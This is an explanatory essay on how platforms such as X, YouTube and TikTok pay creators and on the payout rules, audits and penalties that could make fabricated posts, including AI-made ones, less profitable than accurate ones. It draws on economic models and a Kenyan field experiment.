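# Designing creator payment rules that reward accuracy rather than engagement

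## How creators are paid now and what the payment rewards

Online platforms pay some of the people who post on them, called creators. The payout rule is the formula a platform uses to calculate how much a creator earns for what they post. X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and TikTok all use some form of engagement pay, which rises with views, clicks, watching time or reactions. The money comes from advertising and subscriptions, both of which depend on attention, and platforms can count attention cheaply and within seconds.

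Engagement pay doesn't depend on whether a post is true, so an accurate report and an invented one earn the same if the same number of people look at them. This has become a bigger problem since generative AI made it almost free to produce a fabricated post, meaning a post whose factual claim somebody invented, with or without AI. Economists have long studied how people respond when an employer pays for only one part of a job, and much of that work applies to platforms.

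### What X pays for

X replaced its payout rule in September 2026 with a scheme called Original Content Rewards. Newcomers could apply as soon as X announced the change in August, and members of the older scheme could apply from 8 September, according to Engadget's *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program*.

X pays creators for qualified impressions. Its help page, *Original Content Rewards Program*, defines one as a unique impression (view) from a subscriber to one of the Premium plans, on the Home Timeline (the main feed), with at least half of the post visible. Repeat views by the same account do not count, and neither do paid, promoted, artificial or fraudulent ones. The trade site Social Media Today puts Premium subscribers at fewer than 1% of X's users, so X pays creators for the attention of a small, self-selected readership.

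To join X's payment programme, a creator must be at least 18, live in a listed country, pay for Premium, Premium+ or Premium Business, and have at least 500 verified followers. The creator's posts, excluding replies, must also have drawn 500,000 Home Timeline impressions from verified users in the last 90 days, or about 5,600 a day. Political and government organisations cannot join. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee acceptance, because X reviews each application. A rejected applicant can appeal once and must wait 90 days before applying again.

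Payment follows every two weeks, with a minimum of $30. Since September, US creators can take the money only through X Money, the company's own payment service, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X Money will be the only payout option for U.S. creators*, reported. In outline, then, the sum is:

payout = rate × (qualified impressions on posts that pass X's content tests)

The help page gives no figure for the rate. Creators can count their views but cannot work out beforehand what those views will bring.

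The main content test is originality. A post passes if the creator personally wrote, filmed, designed or produced it and it reflects their own "voice, perspective, or expertise". Commentary on other people's material passes too, so long as it adds something. Four kinds of post fail:

- copies
- copies with trivial changes, such as a swapped word, a filter or a different playing speed
- compilations of other people's work without substantial new framing
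- material that somebody other than its maker has carried over from another platform

A fabricated post easily passes this test, because an invented quotation from a minister is something nobody else has written.

X also refuses to pay for "disinformation or misleading content" and for posts on which it shows an approved user-written correction. Its help page doesn't explain how it would identify disinformation when there is no correction, and Social Media Today reports that X has no internal moderation team and relies on its users' corrections to establish what is correct. According to the same article, X has not stated whether its ban on posts made "using automated means" covers AI images and video.

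Since 3 March 2026, X has suspended from payment for 90 days anyone who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made it. A second offence ends payment permanently. The rule penalizes the missing disclosure, so it does not cover a false written account of the same conflict.

### Why X dropped revenue sharing

The previous scheme, Creator Revenue Sharing, began in July 2023. It paid for impressions from verified users and required 5 million organic impressions over three months. Digiday's *X creates a new revenue model for creators* puts the follower requirement at 500 verified followers, while TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) puts it at 2,000 paying followers. The new threshold of 500,000 counts only Home Timeline views by verified users, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable.

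X's revenue sharing paid well for content the company did not want. Digiday described people earning money by repeating others' posts, aggregating news and deliberately provoking anger. Akdogan (2026) recalls in *X Original Content Rewards*, a guide from a firm that sells tools for managing X accounts, that a sharp reply under a famous account's post could earn more than a thoughtful post on the creator's own profile.

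X tried twice in the spring of 2026 to fix the scheme. In March it proposed giving more weight to views from a creator's home region, after it emerged that dozens of popular accounts posting about American politics were based outside America. Elon Musk, who controls X, dropped the plan when prominent users complained. In April Nikita Bier, the head of product, announced that X had cut payouts to aggregators, accounts that mostly repost other people's material, to 60% for that payment cycle. He said a further 20% cut would follow in the next cycle, along with a permanent deduction for people who habitually put "BREAKING" on their posts.

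Social Media Today's view that the April cuts would, at least in theory, make false information less profitable seems only half right. Cutting aggregators' pay reduces what they earn from spreading other people's false stories, but it reduces what they earn from spreading true ones by the same amount. The person who made up a false story is an original author, and Bier was moving money towards original authors. The deduction for "BREAKING" applies to a style of headline that dishonest posters can easily drop and honest ones may have good reason to use.

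Creators could not easily tell what would trigger a cut in their payments. TechRepublic noted that X had not publicly defined clickbait, explained whether the penalty applied to single posts or whole accounts, or made clear whether anyone could appeal. It also complained that X was penalising creators for behaviour its own formula had made profitable.

By August X had come to a similar view. Allegra Jacchia, who leads its work on creator products, wrote that revenue sharing "had reached a point where its incentives were misaligned" and that X preferred a fresh start to more rules and exceptions (Ammon News, *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards*, 2026, reprinting a TechCrunch report). Her complaint was that creators were "maximizing payouts" when they should have been bringing new content, and it did not concern accuracy.

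### YouTube, TikTok and Meta

YouTube shares the advertising revenue from a video with its creator. To qualify, YouTube requires a channel to have 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of valid public viewing in twelve months or 10 million views of its Shorts (short videos) in 90 days. YouTube has announced that it will raise the viewing requirement for new applicants to 8,000 hours or 20 million Shorts views. Social Media Today reports that the change takes effect on 1 February 2027. YouTube says more than 3 million creators are already in the revenue-sharing programme, and they will keep their places.

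TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for original videos over a minute long based on their originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement (TikTok, 2024). Metricool, a marketing-software firm, explains in its guide *TikTok Creator Rewards Program* that a view must last at least five seconds to count, and that play duration includes both how long people watch and how many finish. Search value comes closest to rewarding usefulness, since people who search for something presumably want an answer, but none of the four measures depends on whether the answer is right.

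Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been trying to attract creators by promising them pay and reach through a programme called Creator Fast Track. On Instagram, it has acted against reposts by limiting their distribution, removing them from the Explore page in 2024. Meta later reported that time spent watching original Reels, its short videos, roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the increase came from removing reposts.

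### Paying for one task when two matter

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account of this problem. When an employer can measure only some parts of a job and pays for those parts, the worker shifts effort towards them. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger as less attention to tasks that are hard to measure and therefore left out of contracts.

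A small version of the model makes the mechanism exact. Suppose a creator divides effort between reach, r (a better opening line, a hotter topic, faster posting), and checking, c (ringing a source, finding the original document). The platform pays β for each unit of reach and nothing for checking. The creator does care about being right, out of pride or fear of embarrassment, and this is worth v for each unit of checking. The effort costs (r² + c²)/2 + krc. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much an hour spent on one task makes the other more burdensome. The creator chooses r and c to make this as large as possible:

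βr + vc − (r² + c²)/2 − krc

At the best choice, one more unit of either task brings in exactly what it costs, so β = r + kc and v = c + kr. Solving the two equations gives, as long as both answers are positive:

r = (β − kv) / (1 − k²)

c = (v − kβ) / (1 − k²)

The pay for reach, β, has a minus sign in the formula for checking, so raising it reduces checking. With k = 0.5 and v = 10, the creator does 6.7 units of checking when β is 10, 3.3 when β is 15, and none when β is 20. Checking falls because time spent on reach pays more, even though nobody has penalised checking and the creator cares about the truth as much as before.

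To increase checking, the platform can lower β, which reduces reach, or it can also pay creators γ per unit of checking, which changes v in the formulas to v + γ. To keep checking constant when β rises by one, γ has to rise by k. In the example, the platform would have to pay another 50 cents for checking for every extra dollar it pays for reach.

All of this depends on k being positive, which is open to dispute. If readers notice errors and stop following people who make them, checking builds an audience, and engagement pay already rewards it. Balbuzanov and colleagues raise a similar point about newspapers, where the writer's name is prominent, so a misleading headline could drive away that writer's readers later. The argument is strongest where readers soon learn the truth and remember who misled them. It is much weaker for a post in a feed by an account the reader has never seen before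 and will not see again.

With its originality test, X measures and pays for one more task. This should shift effort from copying to original work, as X wants. Checking facts remains unpaid, and in the model creators may do even less of it, because another paid task now competes for the same hours.

Paying γ, the obvious response, is difficult because γ is hard to measure. Ground truth is a trusted answer, available at the time of payment, to whether a claim is true. Many claims have no such answer by then. X pays every two weeks, and while a post about Saturday's football result has ground truth by Sunday, a post claiming that a company is hiding its losses may have none for years.

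When a platform can check claims against ground truth, it can base payment on the result. Otherwise it has to rely on reports from raters, other users or the creator, and it matters whether they have a reason to be honest. Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible if each person earns the most by reporting what they believe. A bonus for agreeing with the majority of raters is not incentive compatible, because a rater who thinks a claim is false but expects the others to call it true earns more by calling it true. Engagement pay is not incentive compatible either. If flat statements get more views than doubtful ones, a creator who thinks a rumour has a one in ten chance of being true earns more by stating it as fact.

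### Pay per click in a Kenyan newsroom

Experimental evidence on how engagement pay affects what people publish is scarce, according to Balbuzanov and colleagues. Their field experiment is unusually good because a real publisher assigned the pay rules at random.

The publisher was an online news outlet in Kenya, founded in 2014 to supply local news, with up to 6.1 million unique readers a month. Freelancers needed no qualifications and could write articles of up to 500 words on any topic. Editors in Nairobi published anything that met a minimum standard. The outlet paid 100 Kenyan shillings, about $0.96 at the time, for each published article. These writers had much more in common with platform creators than with staff reporters.

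For five months, from 2 September 2017 to 31 January 2018, the outlet kept 72 writers on pay per article and moved 74 others to pay per click. Another 71 could choose between the two. The outlet did not tell the writers that the new contracts were part of an experiment, and the editors did not know which contract each writer had.

Under pay per click, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing. Between 400 and 800 views it earned 125 shillings per 1,000 views, so it took 800 views to match the old fee. Each further 1,000 views added 12 shillings, with no cap. The outlet chose these numbers so that expected earnings would be the same under either contract if writers didn't change how they worked. Based on past traffic, though, 44% of articles would have earned less than the old fee, including 27% that would have earned nothing, while nearly 11% would have earned at least double.

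The table gives the averages for writers on pay per article and the estimated effect of pay per click.

| Outcome | Pay per article | Change under pay per click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 (−74%) |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 (+107%) |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Earnings per writer per day, in shillings | 62 | −30 (−49%) |
| Earnings per article, in shillings | 100 | +54 |
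| Minutes spent preparing an article (writers' own reports) | 31 | +8 (+25%) |
| Share of articles on politics | 35% | +33 points |
| Share of articles on national news | 38% | +19 points |
| Editors' quality rating, 1 to 5 | 2.69 | −0.04 (not significant) |

Two of these numbers differ from the paper's text, which gives the gain in daily views as 717 and reports that views per article tripled. A 107% rise fits a gain of 771, and adding 3,925 to 1,320 nearly quadruples it.

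The change doubled the outlet's traffic and reduced its wage bill, while the writers mostly earned less. Those who kept publishing earned more per article, but they published so much less that their daily income halved.

Why did output collapse, when the stakes for each article had gone up? The authors' model, a relative of the one above, lets writers choose how many articles to write as well as how hard to work on each. An article's views are the writer's effort plus luck, and luck has an average m and a variance σ². Suppose the writer earns β per view, extra effort e costs c₁e² per article, writing n articles costs a further c₂n², and ρ measures the writer's dislike of risk. The best choices are then:

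e = β / 2c₁

n = (β / 2c₂) × (β / 4c₁ + m − ρβσ² / 2)

or no articles at all, if the second expression comes out negative. Under a flat fee, by contrast, extra effort is zero, because nothing rewards it. Pay per click always raises effort. It cuts output for writers whose dislike of risk, multiplied by the luck involved, is large enough, and can raise it for the rest. The data fit. The drop came overwhelmingly from writers who had described themselves in a survey as reluctant to take risks, and those who liked risk hardly changed, although only 58.5% of writers answered the survey.

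The risk term σ² would remain if creators were paid according to unreliable judgments of accuracy instead of views. Risk-averse writers would again be the first to cut back, including honest ones who fear being misjudged.

The most useful finding is that the remaining writers used their extra eight minutes to shift toward politics and national stories, which drew more readers, and away from the local news that the outlet existed to provide. Their headlines contained 17% fewer positive words, though no more negative ones, and the body of their articles became 58% more negative in tone. A software classifier also scored their articles as 83% more toxic, meaning rude or abusive. That figure deserves less weight because the starting level was tiny (0.0042 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the effect did not hold in two of the paper's three robustness checks.

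The size of the other effects is also uncertain. The experiment began between a presidential election and its court-ordered rerun, and the gap in views was widest in the first three months, when political excitement was highest. The rise in daily views also narrowly loses statistical significance under one alternative estimation method. The gap in political coverage overstates how much pay per click increased political coverage by its own writers, because the other group wrote less about politics at the same time. Editors often rejected duplicate stories, and the authors suspect that writers paid by the click were getting to the political ones first.

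Total views did not rise among writers who could choose between pay per click and a flat fee. Only 31% of them chose pay per click, and many who could have drawn a large readership stayed with the flat fee.

Nobody checked whether the articles were true. The closest measure of accuracy was the rating editors gave each article before publication. Their instructions were to consider accuracy, depth, impartiality and style and to ignore likely popularity. The rating barely changed, and its margin of error, roughly −0.2 to +0.1 points, rules out a large fall. But the editors gave one number for all four qualities and read the submissions without investigating them, so an article with a factual error but better storytelling could easily have received the same rating.

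## Compare the cost of an accurate post with that of a fabricated one

The Kenyan writers raised their views by choosing more popular subjects, but they still had to write each article. A creator with AI tools can skip both the research and the writing. An example with made-up numbers shows how much skipping them is worth.

The platform in the example pays $0.25 per 1,000 impressions. This rate is based on a creator in X's old programme, who told Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising, that 10 million impressions earned roughly $2,500. X does not publish a rate, so the figure is only illustrative. An accurate post costs $40, assuming two hours of reading and phone calls at $20 an hour. A fabricated post costs $0.10 for the AI tools and a few seconds of attention. Each post gets 100,000 impressions.

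| | Accurate post | Fabricated post |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40 | $0.10 |
| Earnings from 100,000 impressions | $25 | $25 |
| Profit or loss | −$15 | +$24.90 |
| Impressions needed to break even | 160,000 | 400 |

Changing the pay rate doesn't change the gap in profit between the two posts, because both earn the same and only their costs differ. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of pro-China accounts, cites journalists' reports that TikTok pays between $0.50 and $1.00 per 1,000 views, which is two to four times the rate in the example. At $0.50, the accurate post makes a profit of $10 and the fabricated post makes $49.90. At $1.00, they make $60 and $99.90. The fabricated post is $39.90 ahead at both rates.

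A very low rate hurts accurate posts most. Another X creator complained of receiving $54 for close to 100 million impressions. At that rate, an accurate post would need about 74 million impressions to cover its cost, and a fabricated one about 185,000.

### Hundreds of posts and one pot of money

Someone who can make a post for ten cents can publish many without knowing which will succeed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes creators who mass-produce AI content, hoping a few pieces will spread. The news site 404 Media compared this practice to a brute-force attack on platforms' algorithms.

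Suppose a fabricator publishes 300 posts in a day, for $30. If two get 100,000 views each and the rest get none, the posts bring in $50. The fabricator breaks even if one post in 250 gets 100,000 views. A careful writer finishes four posts in an eight-hour day, at a cost of $160, and loses $60 even if all four get 100,000 views. If a successful post instead gets a million views and earns $250, the careful writer needs about one success in six posts to break even, and the fabricator needs one in 2,500.

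Accurate writers lose even more if the platform divides a fixed sum among creators. Suppose it shares $2,500 a day in proportion to impressions. With 100 posts of equal reach, each earns $25, as in the table. If one person then adds 300 fabricated posts with the same reach, each of the 400 posts earns $6.25, whether total impressions rise or stay the same. The fabricator collects $1,875 after spending $30. Everyone else's combined income falls from $2,500 to $625, and the loss on an accurate post grows from $15 to $33.75.

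The 300 hasty posts are unlikely to reach as many people each as the others do. But even if they averaged a tenth of the others' impressions, the fabricator would still receive $577. That gives more people a reason to fabricate posts until each one earns no more than the ten cents it costs, which happens at 25,000 posts. The same $2,500 would cover the full cost of only 62 accurate posts.

### What AI-made posts have earned

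*Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up providers' own counts and estimates that people generate about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, or 17 million a day, 3.8 billion of them a year with the service Grok Imagine. Many of these videos may never have appeared on a platform or made any factual claim. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) looks at false posts specifically, using images and videos that X's users had corrected, and finds that the volume of AI-made ones rises and falls with the availability of generative models.

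The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) gives the clearest account of a creator's income ("slop" is low-quality AI content made in bulk). A man in Pakistan ran a Facebook page, Britain Today, which had 192,000 followers and posted anti-Muslim material for a British audience. He said it earned him around $1,500 a month through Meta's content monetisation tool. At the example's rate, earning that much would take 6 million impressions a month, or 60 posts like the one in the table.

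The Pakistani creator sent the reporters a tutorial like those he had learned from. Its presenter asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news, pastes the summary into the video editor CapCut, which turns the text into a video, and gets ChatGPT to make the thumbnail. Nobody checks the facts. The creator said that he hadn't looked at what the videos said and that his English was poor. The reporters doubted that he could have missed the visual clues.

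Larger operations have run on the same lines:

- ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, traced 128 Facebook pages and groups to a network in Sri Lanka. They had 1.6 million followers, and their ten most viewed posts drew 45 million views. False claims included a video alleging that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had resigned.
- DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identified 26 YouTube channels with AI-written scripts and, on some, AI newsreaders. They mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv.
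- Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, found 340 Facebook pages, run mainly from Vietnam, that had published 355,296 posts since 2025. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of 267 each. Checkers examined 5,894 posts on the pages aimed at Canadians and judged 54% of them false or unsupported.

If one view in twenty led to a reaction, comment or share, the average post in the Vietnamese network would have had more than 5,000 views, well above the 400 that a ten-cent post needs. The operators also spread their posts across many pages. On their busiest day, 4 May 2026, they published 3,919 posts, an average of between 11 and 12 per page. RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026) describes a similar but smaller case from an Australian investigation, in which 14 foreign-run accounts posted about 370 images in a week. A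 limit on posts per account would therefore do little to stop people who can open more accounts.

The reach figures may include views of footage that was not fabricated. ISD's most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, was footage of a real rally. DFRLab's total of more than 1.8 billion counts views over each channel's whole life, and the oldest channel dates from 2007, so some of those views may have come before the AI videos.

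The income figures are even weaker. Stuff's *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (2026) notes that individual pages' earnings from Meta are not public, so most of what outsiders know comes from creators themselves. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that the man at the centre of the Sri Lankan network claims to have earned $300,000. At $0.25 per 1,000 impressions, that would take 1.2 billion impressions. Meta may pay much more than that, but he runs an academy that teaches people to make money on Facebook, which gives him a reason to exaggerate. *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month* (Michelle, 2026) reports that a creator in Mississippi says he makes over $10,000 a month from fictional Facebook posts written with AI to provoke outrage.

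Platform payout rules don't cover all of the money. The Vietnamese network used Facebook to send readers to its own websites and earned its money from adverts there. RMIT reports that linking to fake news sites was also the most common method among the Australian cases. On YouTube, DFRLab saw adverts running on the 26 channels but could not establish whether the channels received a share. A better payout rule would therefore reduce the income of people like the Pakistani creator, but not the Vietnamese operators' advertising income.

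### A bonus that needs no AI detector

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) uses an economic model to study what a platform could do about this if it can't tell AI posts from human ones. The model covers a single topic, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, and the many variations within it (breed, setting, style). For each variation x, p(x) is the share of the audience that wants it, g(x) is its share of what the AI produces, and q(x) is its share of the posts on the platform.

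Each creator makes one post. Making it by hand costs c and gives exactly the variation the creator had in mind. Using AI costs nothing, but gives a random variation drawn from g. Either way the post earns its creator

V(x) = (1 − γ) × (p(x) / q(x))^α

where γ is the platform's cut and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earnings fall as similar posts crowd in. A post earns more when many people want its variation and few creators supply it.

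The platform's revenue is highest when the posts match the audience exactly (q = p). Chaimanowong proves that this can't happen unless the AI's output already matches the audience. If q did equal p, every post would earn 1 − γ. A creator working by hand would earn only 1 − γ − c, so everyone would switch to AI. The posts would then match the AI's output, g, which differs from p, and this contradicts the assumption that q = p.

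The proposed remedy is a flat bonus, w, for every post whose revenue reaches a set threshold. High revenue is a sign that a variation is scarce, usually because the AI rarely produces it. People working by hand can aim for that variation, while AI users produce it only by luck, so the bonus favours manual work even though the platform doesn't check how posts are made.

In one of Chaimanowong's examples, half the audience wants variation A and half wants B, but the AI produces A nine times out of ten. The platform keeps 85% of revenue, α is 1/2 and a handmade post costs 0.15, which is what it would earn in a perfectly matched market. Solving the equations with no bonus gives 95% of creators using AI and only 14% of posts being B. With the most profitable bonus, about 0.09, AI use falls to 80% and B's share doubles to 28%. The platform's profit rises from 0.783 to 0.803 after paying the bonus.

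A simulation with a real image-style AI model gave a similar gain in profit, from 0.781 to 0.806. When Chaimanowong lowered the threshold so that more posts qualified, revenue rose again but profit fell to 0.789.

The gains depend on an unrealistic commission. Chaimanowong's examples give the platform 85% or 90% of revenue, but the paper puts the real commissions of companies such as Meta and YouTube at 30% to 45%. With a 40% commission and the other numbers in the A and B example unchanged, any bonus lowers the platform's profit, because the platform pays the whole bonus and keeps only 40% of the extra revenue. Even with an 85% commission, the bonus stops being worthwhile if the AI improves enough to make B one time in five.

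A more basic problem for accuracy is that the bonus depends on revenue. If the running example adds a $20 bonus for any post that earns at least $25, the accurate post makes $5, which is an improvement, but the fabricated one makes $44.90. The model also limits each creator to one post, so it leaves out someone who publishes 300.

### When to make creators disclose AI

A platform can instead require creators to label AI content, as Meta and YouTube do and X does for war videos. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) work out when this requirement is worthwhile.

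In their model a handmade post has quality 1 and costs c. An AI post has quality v and costs only δc, with δ between 0 and 1. The platform takes a share r. Its detector is right with probability β. Once viewers know that AI made a post, they value it at a fraction f of its quality, and f varies between creators because some audiences mind more than others. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers mark the post down by a further factor k, and the platform imposes a penalty p. The creator's three choices then pay:

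- by hand: (1 − r) − c
- AI, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc
- AI, hidden: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

The next table uses the values from the paper's illustrations (r = 0.3, β = 0.6, k = 0.8, c = 0.5) and assumes that AI posts are as good as handmade ones (v = 1) and cost a fifth as much.

| Audience's acceptance of AI (f) | By hand | AI, disclosed | AI, hidden, no penalty | AI, hidden, penalty 0.3 |
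|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Without a penalty, the first two creators hide their AI use, while the third discloses it because their audience hardly minds. A penalty of 0.3, close to the level the paper's formula recommends here, leads the first creator to return to manual work and the second to disclose their AI use.

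Compared with relying on the detector alone, the disclosure rule raises the platform's profit in this example from 0.218 to 0.251. The share of creators using AI falls from 95% to 57%, and creators' combined earnings drop from 0.39 to 0.31. Wu and colleagues prove that disclosure always reduces creators' combined earnings.

They also find that the platform gains from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost saving are both intermediate. If AI posts are poor, the rule mostly discourages AI use and brings little extra engagement. If AI posts are very good, labels make viewers undervalue them, and the best penalty for hiding AI falls to zero. Since AI is improving quickly, a disclosure rule that suits a platform this year might not for long.

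The model assumes that a human creator whom the detector wrongly flags can appeal at no cost, but *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identifies six platforms that restrict pay for AI content and found no appeal process for those restrictions on any of them. False accusations are also a concern. YouTube closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views in a drive against AI slop, and human creators who never show their faces say YouTube has penalised them too, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*.

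### False without AI, true with it

Neither model represents whether a post is true. Both focus on managing AI use, but people were fabricating news for money long before they had AI to help. EDMO's *Holocaust for sale* describes the young Macedonians who earned thousands of dollars a month in 2016 from sensational stories supporting Donald Trump. Britain Today also posted a real video of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, with a caption that made false claims about Muslims. Many of the AI-made videos DFRLab studied, however, summarised real events.

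Some operations now hire actors to get past AI rules. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) reports on "ghost creators", who reach millions of viewers with near-identical videos attacking Democrats. The actors read AI-written scripts to the camera, so YouTube's automatic AI labels don't apply. The Next Web mentions a listing that offered $26 a script. At $0.25 per 1,000 impressions, such a video needs 104,000 impressions to cover the actor's fee, still fewer than the accurate post needs.

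Medium, Pixiv and Reddit go further than disclosure and refuse to pay for any AI-generated content. Suppose the platform in the running example did the same and could enforce the ban perfectly. The fabricator would have to make up stories by hand, which might take 15 minutes, or $5 of work. That post would break even at 20,000 impressions, and at 100,000 it would make a $20 profit while the accurate post lost $15. The ban would cut the fabricator's lead from $39.90 to $35. It would also end pay for honest creators who do their own research and use AI to write it up.

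## Decide which claims to check, how often, and what a false one should cost

Banning AI would barely reduce the fabricator's lead, so a platform has to check what posts claim and take money from creators whose claims prove false. Because it can't check everything, it has to choose which claims to check and how often, and make the penalty large enough to make up for the false posts it misses.

### Sort claims by what could settle them

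Suppose four creators post about the same government minister.

| Kind of claim | Example | Suitable judge |
|---|---|---|
| A coming event will settle it | "She will resign before Friday" | The event |
| A reviewer can check it now | "She voted against the bill in March" | A trained reviewer with the voting record |
| Disputed, or dependent on context | "Her reforms lengthened hospital waiting lists" | Other users, ideally ones who usually disagree |
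| Opinion or satire | "She is a disgrace" | Nobody |

Some claims are harder to check than they look. *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) gives the example of cancer deaths, which are rising in total but not after adjusting for age. A reviewer could confirm the total in a minute and still approve a misleading post, so a claim like this belongs in the third row.

Satire is hard to classify because many definitions of fake news depend on the author's intent. Van Alstyne (2022), in *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem*, points out that such a definition would not count Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion as fake news, although it caused panic. A platform can't observe intent, but it can ask creators to label satire and opinion, then show those labels to readers. The R Street Institute's *Free-Market Solutions to Misinformation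 and Disinformation on Social Networks* proposes a stricter rule that would keep opinions out of people's feeds unless they or their moderators agreed to receive them.

If only checkable claims can cost a creator money, creators have a reason to stop making them. Instead of "The minister has resigned," a creator can write "people are saying the minister is finished," which avoids the risk of a penalty and may get just as many views. In the running example, such a post costs ten cents, earns $25 and can never be penalized. Honest creators would also be tempted to write vaguely, because it protects them from a reviewer's mistakes.

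The platform can counter this by paying less for posts that contain no checkable claim. At a tenth of the normal rate, the vague post would make a profit of $2.40. The lower rate should apply only to subjects such as news, health and finance, because it would be unfair to comedians and cooks, whose posts don't depend on factual claims.

### How large the loss has to be

Suppose a fabricated post costs c to make and earns R if nobody catches it. The platform catches it with probability q. It then cancels the payment and takes a further amount, L, from the creator's reserve, which is money of the creator's that the platform holds and can keep if it finds a claim false. On average the post makes:

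(1 − q)R − qL − c

Fabrication stops paying when this is zero or less, which means:

q ≥ (R − c) / (R + L)

With R = $25, c = $0.10 and no reserve, the platform has to catch 99.6% of fabricated posts. Withholding pay can't stop fabrication this cheap, because a fabricator who is caught loses only ten cents. With L = $225, catching just under 10% is enough. The next table gives the loss needed at other detection rates.

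| Share of fabricated posts the platform catches | Loss needed on top of the cancelled payment |
|---|---|
| 50% | $24.80 |
| 20% | $99.50 |
| 10% | $224 |
| 5% | $473 |
| 1% | $2,465 |

A platform that relies on outside fact-checkers is probably near the bottom of this table. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of false stories in the 2022 US midterm elections.

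Deterring fabrication isn't enough, because accurate posts must also earn more than fabricated ones. If C is the cost of an accurate post, that happens when:

q(R + L) > C − c

In the example C − c is $39.90, so with L = $225 the platform has to catch 16% of fabricated posts instead of 10%. Even then the accurate post loses $15 and the fabricated one loses slightly more, so a sensible creator would publish neither.

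The accurate post needs at least another $15 to break even, and the platform would do better to pay a bonus only on posts that a reviewer has checked and passed. If it adds $20 to every post it hasn't caught, uncaught fabricated posts receive the money too, and the detection rate needed to stop fabrication rises from 10% to 17%. If reviewers check one post in ten and make no mistakes, a $200 bonus for each pass is worth an average of $20 per accurate post and nothing to a fabricator. Accurate posts then make $5 on average, although nine out of ten still lose $15.

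### Reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers will sometimes punish honest creators. Suppose they wrongly fail 5% of the accurate posts they check. With one post in ten checked and L = $225, a careful writer loses $250 once in every 200 posts, or $1.25 a post. Each mistake also costs the writer a $200 bonus, or another $1 a post. The writer's average profit falls from $5 to $2.75 a post.

To save money on reviewers, the platform could check one post in a hundred and raise L to $2,465. The writer's average loss from fines would still be about $1.25 a post, but it would come as a single loss of $2,490 about once every 2,000 posts. Such a rare, large fine would probably drive away risk-averse writers first, as pay per click did in Kenya. This limits how far a platform can cut checks by raising fines.

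### Random audits

In an audit, a trusted reviewer checks a random sample of posts, so creators can't predict which ones will be checked. *Aegon* (2026), a proposed system for paying publishers when AI services use their articles, spot-checks 5% of transactions by default. Publishers who repeatedly fail face more audits and then suspension. In the running example, a 5% rate would require a loss 19 times as large as the payment. Aegon's checks also cost much less than fact-checking, because a computer only has to confirm that the publisher delivered the text it reported delivering.

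If a factual audit takes half an hour at $20 an hour, auditing a tenth of posts costs $1 per post published. The platform can spend this money better by varying the rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an organisation that pays people according to what they report about themselves and sets a separate audit probability for each possible report. For creators, the obvious thing to vary the rate by is earnings. With L fixed at $225, the rate needed to stop fabrication is about:

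- 1% for a post that earns $2.50
- 10% for one that earns $25
- 53% for one that earns $250
- 92% for one that earns $2,500

A platform that knows a post's earnings before it pays can therefore ignore most posts and check almost all of the highest-earning ones. This would work well against the fabricator from the previous section, who published 300 posts and earned money on two. Auditing those two would cost $20 and remove the whole day's income.

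Another option with a low audit rate is to cancel a creator's entire fortnightly payment when one post fails. Someone who publishes 300 fabricated posts in a fortnight has a 95% chance of failing at least once if 1% of posts are audited. At the same audit rate, a careful writer with 40 posts has a 2% chance of losing the fortnight's pay unfairly if reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. The fabricator's best response is to spread the posts over many accounts. An account with 12 posts, about the number the Vietnamese network published per page on its busiest day, has only an 11% chance of failing.

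The condition gives only a minimum for L, because it depends on what the creator gains and not on the harm done. A false medical claim might earn the creator $25 and do far more than $25 of damage. *Audited Auctions* (2026) models online advertising with audits after the advertiser has bought the space and penalties that depend on the harm to others. In the model, harmful advertisers don't bid because they expect these penalties, and those who do bid still have a reason to bid honestly.

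### Delay, suspension and new accounts

Some false claims come to light without an audit if the platform waits to pay. If holding payments for 90 days instead of two weeks raised the share caught from 5% to 10%, the loss needed from the reserve would fall from $473 to $224. But the wait is much harder on honest creators than on fabricators. Someone who finishes four accurate posts every working day would spend about $10,400 before the first payment arrived, compared with $26 for fabricating the same number of posts.

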